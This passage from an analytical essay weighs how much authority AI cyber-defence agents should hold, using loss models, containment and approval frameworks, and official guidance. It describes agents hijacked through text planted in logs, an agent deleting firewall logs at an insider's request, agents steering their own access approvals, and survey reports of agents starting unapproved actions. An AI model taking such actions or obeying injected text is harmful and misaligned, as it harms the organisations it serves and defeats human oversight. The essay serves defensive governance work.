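Moving an agent from read-only to containment permissions cuts the expected loss from intrusions by 18 and adds only 1.7 in other losses. Going from containment to full control cuts the intrusion loss by another 2 but adds 20.2 in other losses.

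Full control beats containment only when 1,000q + 12 < 40q + 13, so q must be below about 0.1%. Read-only beats containment only when q is above about 49%. Nobody has a precise estimate of q, but the company doesn't need one because these thresholds are so far apart.

More frequent intrusions wouldn't make full control the better choice either. Even if an intrusion were certain, the loss would be 121.8 with containment and 122.0 with full control. The result depends most on the estimate of H for full control, which would have to fall from 1,000 to 90 before the two scopes had equal losses.

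In the example, full control prevents only a little more loss than containment does. This assumption is plausible for current agents, which often plan incomplete repairs, but the difference could grow as agents improve.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same q for every scope, but q may rise as the scope grows. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies warn that every component added to an agent gives attackers another way in. If q were 0.05 under full control, the total for that scope would rise from 32 to 62.

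The formula also treats a hijacking and an intrusion as separate events, although an intruder may cause both by planting text in the agent's logs. Suppose every hijacking happens this way, in a fifth of intrusions, so that q is still 0.02. A hijacked agent stops defending, so the company loses the full 300 from the intrusion as well as H. The expected loss under containment is then

0.08 × 120 + 0.02 × (300 + 40) + 1 = 17.4

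Harm is still 30.1 with read-only permissions and 36.0 with full control. Containment permissions remain the best choice until intruders can hijack the agent in about 79% of intrusions. In an experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, planted telemetry fooled older models 90% of the time, which is above that threshold, so an agent as easy to fool as those models should be read-only.

Expected losses also don't show how bad the worst year could be. A 2% chance of losing $1 million costs $20,000 on average, but a small company might not survive losing the full $1 million. Such a company should avoid giving an agent full control even if the average cost looks acceptable.

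### Reading and changing

Microsoft advises separating the roles for reading and writing. This reduces the expected loss because what an agent reads mostly affects q and what it can change mostly affects H. The agencies suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them and an expiry date on anything one delegates to another. A hijacked reader could still send the other agent a false request, so the request needs checking before the other agent acts on it.

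An agent should also have write access only to the files its task requires. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, and investigators lose evidence. Installing patches doesn't require write access to logs, and the agencies recommend that agents not have it.

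### Actions that can be undone

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that irreversible tasks need stricter limits on authority and liability than reversible ones. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. By this standard, even a read-only agent can do irreversible harm if its answers reach outsiders, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret.

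An action is reversible in practice only if somebody can reverse it quickly. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing agents that defend networks, would require a rehearsed way to undo every action classed as reversible. If the rehearsal failed or took too long, the agent would lose the authority to take that action until it passed another test.

The speed of reversal matters because harm builds up until the action is reversed. If disconnecting a server costs a company $2,000 an hour, a wrong disconnection costs about $330 if someone reverses it in ten minutes and $16,000 if nobody notices for eight hours.

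One of Kang and colleagues' scenarios shows how hard it can be to classify actions. An agent sees many files being renamed on an important server and suspects ransomware, but the cause is a planned migration. The agent isolates the server, ends user sessions and freezes a login used by software, which interrupts a service for customers. Kang and colleagues treat this response as reversible, but elsewhere in the paper they give freezing such a login on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. The response is successfully undone in the scenario, but only after customers have lost service.

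### Temporary authority

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes treating each delegation to an agent as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". The software checks these conditions whenever the agent acts, and an agent that delegates part of its task has to pass on narrower authority. An OAuth token can also expire, but its contents stay fixed once a service has issued it, so it can't adapt if, for example, the user wants the agent to read email only from inside the office network.

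Storing the result of a single permission check can undo the benefit of a time limit. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts up. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent uses its stored approval to reach sensitive account functions. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request and replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends.

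Temporary authority protects better against a stolen credential than against prompt injection. Suppose an agent needs a powerful credential for 50 hours a year. If the credential is active only during those hours, a stolen copy tried at a random moment would work 0.6% of the time, while a permanent one would always work. But a prompt injection takes effect while the agent is working, which is when the credential is most likely to be active, so what the credential allows matters more against that attack than how long it lasts.

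### Approval before and review after

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, including resetting systems and deleting critical records. They also want the designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify the attacker's action as routine.

In the invented example, approval has to be very effective to justify giving the agent full control. Suppose the agent can contain an attack by itself but needs approval for anything more. Even if the approver answered instantly and caught all the agent's extra mistakes, they would still have to prevent about 90% of the extra harm a hijacker could attempt for this arrangement to result in less harm than containment alone. The testers who supervised Claude Code rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands.

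Kang and colleagues argue that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand an action and override it in time. They propose estimating the probability of a timely override from records of how quickly staff respond to alerts and from regular tests of the controls. Such an estimate would be more informative than recording that a human is "in the loop".

Oversight also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues note that one person can supervise only so many agents before fatigue causes errors. They suggest that for some high-stakes tasks, monitoring could make an agent more expensive than a human worker.

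Some defensive actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, give the example of an electricity grid that has to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. In such cases, people must set the limits in advance and review the action afterwards. In their scenario, the system may block traffic and isolate parts of the network, but it needs human authorisation to operate physical switches or change the settings that protect equipment.

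This is a good argument for automatic responses, but a weaker one for giving language models more authority. In the simulated networks described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to secure the machines. A response needed within milliseconds would have to come from simpler software, which engineers can test more thoroughly.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works best when the actions are reversible, because the reviewer can still limit the damage. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, a review can only help prevent later mistakes.

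### Widening permissions in an emergency

A company could give its agent containment powers at all times and full control only during an emergency. In Kang and colleagues' design, the agent could temporarily isolate live systems that are normally off limits if there is strong evidence of ransomware and recent proof that the agent's own software is intact.

In the invented example, let w be the share of hijackings that occur while the agent has full control. If emergency powers prevent as much loss as permanent ones and add almost no mistakes, the expected loss is

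0.02 × (40 + 960w) + 10 + 1 = 11.8 + 19.2w

If hijackings came at random and emergencies took up 1% of the year, the total would be about 12.0, which is better than the 13.8 for containment alone. But hijackings are unlikely to be random, because an attacker inside the network is often the reason for the emergency. If half of them occurred during emergencies, the total would be 21.4. Widening the agent's permissions during emergencies is worthwhile only if less than about 10% of hijackings occur then.

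An attacker might stage an emergency to obtain the wider powers, so the trigger should not depend on one source that an attacker can write to. Kang and colleagues recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware for an agent that isolates machines too readily, and the same rule would make an emergency harder to fake. The agencies say that agents should never be able to change their own privileges, which would rule out letting the defending agent declare the emergency itself.

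The wider permissions should also apply only to named systems and expire automatically, because responders busy with an attack may forget to withdraw them. Extending them should require a new decision by a person.

The agencies also recommend restricting an agent automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but an intruder might be able to make a working defensive agent look faulty so that it loses the permissions it needs.

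### SecODD and the safe harbour

SecODD combines many of these choices in one framework. The name comes from the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, which is the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself. Kang and colleagues define a similar set for a defending agent:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A is the set of system types, T the time periods, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the permitted responses. In the formula, the organisation authorises particular combinations of the four. For example, an agent might be allowed to isolate a test machine during normal supervised operation, but not to isolate a customer-facing server, or to isolate any machine during maintenance. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent can only give advice.

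The agent is always in one of four states: advising, taking reversible actions, taking high-impact actions that someone has authorised in advance, or halted. Staff need at least two independent ways to halt it.

After an incident, investigators would work out how far the organisation running the agent should answer for the action:

Accountability = α × (action was outside the authorised conditions) + β × (1 − probability of a timely override) + γ × (a safe-harbour condition failed)

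Each statement in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. The result is a guide to the evidence and doesn't set damages.

The "safe harbour" has seven conditions. The organisation must declare the authorised conditions, provide human approval and review, and have the agent independently tested. It must also keep logs that reveal tampering, install safety updates on time, rehearse overriding and undoing the agent's actions, and report incidents within set deadlines. Meeting all seven would be evidence of due care, but Kang and colleagues say it would not bring automatic legal immunity.

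Kang and colleagues apply the framework to an agent that can cancel every credential in a company. Maintenance leaves the company's clocks slightly wrong, so one-time login codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks everyone out. The action fails the test because the agent was outside its authorised conditions and contacted a person only after acting. They would remove this power and have the agent slow down login attempts or ask for further proof of identity. Cancelling credentials across the company would require approval from two people.

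The framework improves on a plain permission list by accounting for time and circumstances. However, Kang and colleagues wrote both scenarios themselves and have not tested the framework in a working security team. An organisation also has to foresee the relevant circumstances. The agent that mistook a migration for ransomware went wrong because nobody had listed the migration in its authorised conditions.

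Another weakness is that the accountability formula applies only to actions an agent has taken. It gives no score to a company whose read-only agent observed an intruder stealing all the company's data. If regulators adopted the formula without also imposing a duty to defend, companies might choose read-only agents to avoid blame, even when an agent with permission to contain the attack would reduce the total loss.

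### Least autonomy

SecODD sets limits on an agent's actions, but agents can also influence one another. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient because people usually review permissions one identity at a time. One agent might write a document that persuades another to approve something, and both would be acting within their permissions.

Parisel first measures how far apart two actions are in an organisation:

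d = w × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. The weight w ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the resources are. Suppose Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With a weight of 1.75, an action in Finance and one in Engineering are 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, apart. An action in Operations and one in the legal department, whose smallest shared unit is the whole organisation, are 0.875 apart.

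One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The theory counts this link if the distance spanned by their actions reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. It then treats each agent as if it had the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

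- No agent's actions, including those of agents it can influence, are further apart than a set limit.
- The organisation has explicitly approved every link through which one agent can influence another.
- No agents can combine their authority in certain dangerous ways, such as by influencing the decision to grant themselves access.

In Parisel's example, the limit is 0.5, and a single agent breaks it by writing audit evidence in Operations and reading legal records elsewhere in the company. In another case, one agent requests access to a release and writes the evidence for the request. A second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to grant access. Neither agent's permissions look wrong on their own, but together they let the first agent influence its own approval.

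The theory can help find such connections before anyone deploys the agents. It is conservative by design, so some of the links it finds may never cause harm, and Parisel has demonstrated it only on an invented company. It also can't replace least privilege, because the distance between two actions on the same resource is zero. An agent whose only permissions were to read and delete the payroll database would pass the distance test.

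### What official bodies advise

Official advice favours narrow permissions. The agencies say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend prioritising reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

Read literally, this restriction to low-risk uses would rule out many defending agents, since disconnecting a company's servers is not low-risk. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described agents as a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's autonomy and privileges as confidence grows. Under this approach, an agent could be given the power to contain an attack, but only after testing and with human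 approval for high-impact actions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. That month, NIST (2026) also published a concept paper asking for views on how to identify, authorise and audit agents and how to guard against prompt injection.

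*Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, described a potential project to apply identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of an Identiverse conference session on the results. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on agents' identity and authorisation. Neither document is binding. Better identification would help investigators find out which agent acted and on whose behalf, but it won't by itself settle how much an agent should be able to do.

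Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the European Union's binding rules on AI and cybersecurity only partly cover the risks from agents, because lawmakers wrote them for human operators and static software. Kang and colleagues considered the EU's AI Act and product-security law, along with American and international standards, and concluded that none of them specifies, when an agent is about to take a containment action, whether the agent has the authority to take it or whether a person could intervene in time.

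Yazdinejad and colleagues found similar gaps in G7 and OECD guidance and in United Nations norms on cyber operations. These documents mostly assume that a person makes the important decision, and they contain little about automatic defences that disrupt systems in another country.

### What organisations do

Organisations are giving agents more authority than official bodies advise. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

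Many of them would struggle to review those actions afterwards. Although 84% said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Three quarters had experienced at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had started an action that nobody had approved.

Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Some of the others may also define permissions without considering this one of their top two controls.

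Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Zorz that companies put off restricting a useful agent because they don't want to disrupt it. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software for containing intrusions, so it benefits when companies worry about access.

### Who bears the loss

Permissions affect who suffers a loss as well as how large it is.

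| Choice | Loss it makes more likely | Who is likely to bear it first |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | An intrusion continues until a person acts | The organisation, and people whose data the intruder takes |
| Reversible containment | The agent cuts off healthy machines or accounts | Staff and customers who lose access |
| Full control | A mistake or hijacking destroys data or systems | The organisation, its customers and connected companies |
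| Approval in advance | A response comes too late, or someone approves a harmful action | The same groups, while the approver may get the blame |
| Emergency widening | An attacker gains the agent's temporary powers | The owners and users of the systems it covers |

The people who bear a loss may have no say in the agent's permissions. If the company in the invented example counts only its own losses, full control looks better to the company than containment when outsiders bear more than about 95% of the harm from a hijacking at q = 0.02, or 79% at q = 0.005. A regulator should count those outside losses, and could hold the company liable for them or restrict the agent's powers directly.

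A security team's incentives can also lead it to give an agent too few permissions. If managers blame the team for every outage the agent causes but excuse intrusions the agent lacked the permissions to stop, the team will prefer a read-only agent, even when letting the agent contain attacks would cost the company less.

Responsibility is easier to assign in principle than after an incident. Nandakumara, a security executive, told Zorz that regulators and courts consistently hold the organisation that deployed an agent accountable, never the vendor. This view of the law may be too simple. Kang and colleagues would hold whoever could have prevented a failure responsible for it. The organisation running the agent would answer for badly chosen operating conditions or poor logs, the vendor for an unsafe update, and a cloud provider for failing to deliver evidence.

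Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that responsibility can be spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners when no person approved the action. Naming a responsible person before deployment would help. Nandakumara suggests that the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security should be responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly staff can stop it. A manager who wanted broader permissions for an agent would then also be responsible for any harm those permissions caused.
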